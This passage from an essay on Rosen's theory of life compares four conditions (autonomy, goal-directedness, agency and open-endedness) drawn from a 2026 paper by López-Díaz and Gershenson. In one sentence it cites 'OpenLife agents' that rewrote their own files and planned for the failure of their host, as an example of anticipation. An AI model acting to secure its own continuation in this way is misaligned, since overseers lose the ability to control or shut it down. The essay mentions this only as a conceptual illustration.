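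Rosen was right about that, and his point explains why simulating a cell leaves the graphics cards as they were. It doesn't show that nobody can build a constructor. If chemists found real molecules that behaved like S, T and U, they could put them in a flask and have a physical system that made its own catalysts. The flask and the raw materials would still come from outside, but Rosen's maps also take their materials from outside.

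### Four conditions that can come apart

Not everyone who works in Rosen's tradition thinks that agency is all-or-nothing. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, a paper from June, start from Hofmeyr's systems and add time to them. An organism's constraints act, decay and get rebuilt at different speeds, so closure is something that happens over a period and not at an instant. They distinguish four conditions:

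- autonomy, in which a system regenerates the constraints that make it up while taking in matter from outside;
- goal-directedness, in which its activity favours staying within the limits of what it can survive;
- agency, in which it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen;
- open-endedness, in which it can remake its own ways of sensing and acting, and the norms that determine what counts as doing well.

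These conditions are only partly ordered, and a system can meet some without meeting the others. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a profile of measurable signatures instead of a single verdict. They also delete relations one at a time from the diagram of a complete cell, which produces a family of weaker organisations, down to simple reaction networks.

With their approach, we can ask which of its constraints a system rebuilds and how quickly the others would decay. The OpenLife agents could rewrite their own files and plan for the failure of a host, but they couldn't rebuild their weights or the chips they ran on. Such an agent has some of the anticipation that López-Díaz and Gershenson associate with agency but very little of the autonomy. A glider is almost the opposite, since it regenerates its pattern without anticipating anything.

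We can't tell from the profile whether a computer could simulate an organism completely. The profile is more useful for claims about self-maintenance, because it lets us ask how much of itself a system maintains, and for how long, instead of whether it maintains itself. It also describes organisations between a reaction network and a cell, which an all-or-nothing account treats as not alive. However, López-Díaz and Gershenson warn that their ordering of diagrams isn't an evolutionary sequence. Deleting a relation from a diagram doesn't show that any physical process could add it back. They also call their set of signatures provisional.
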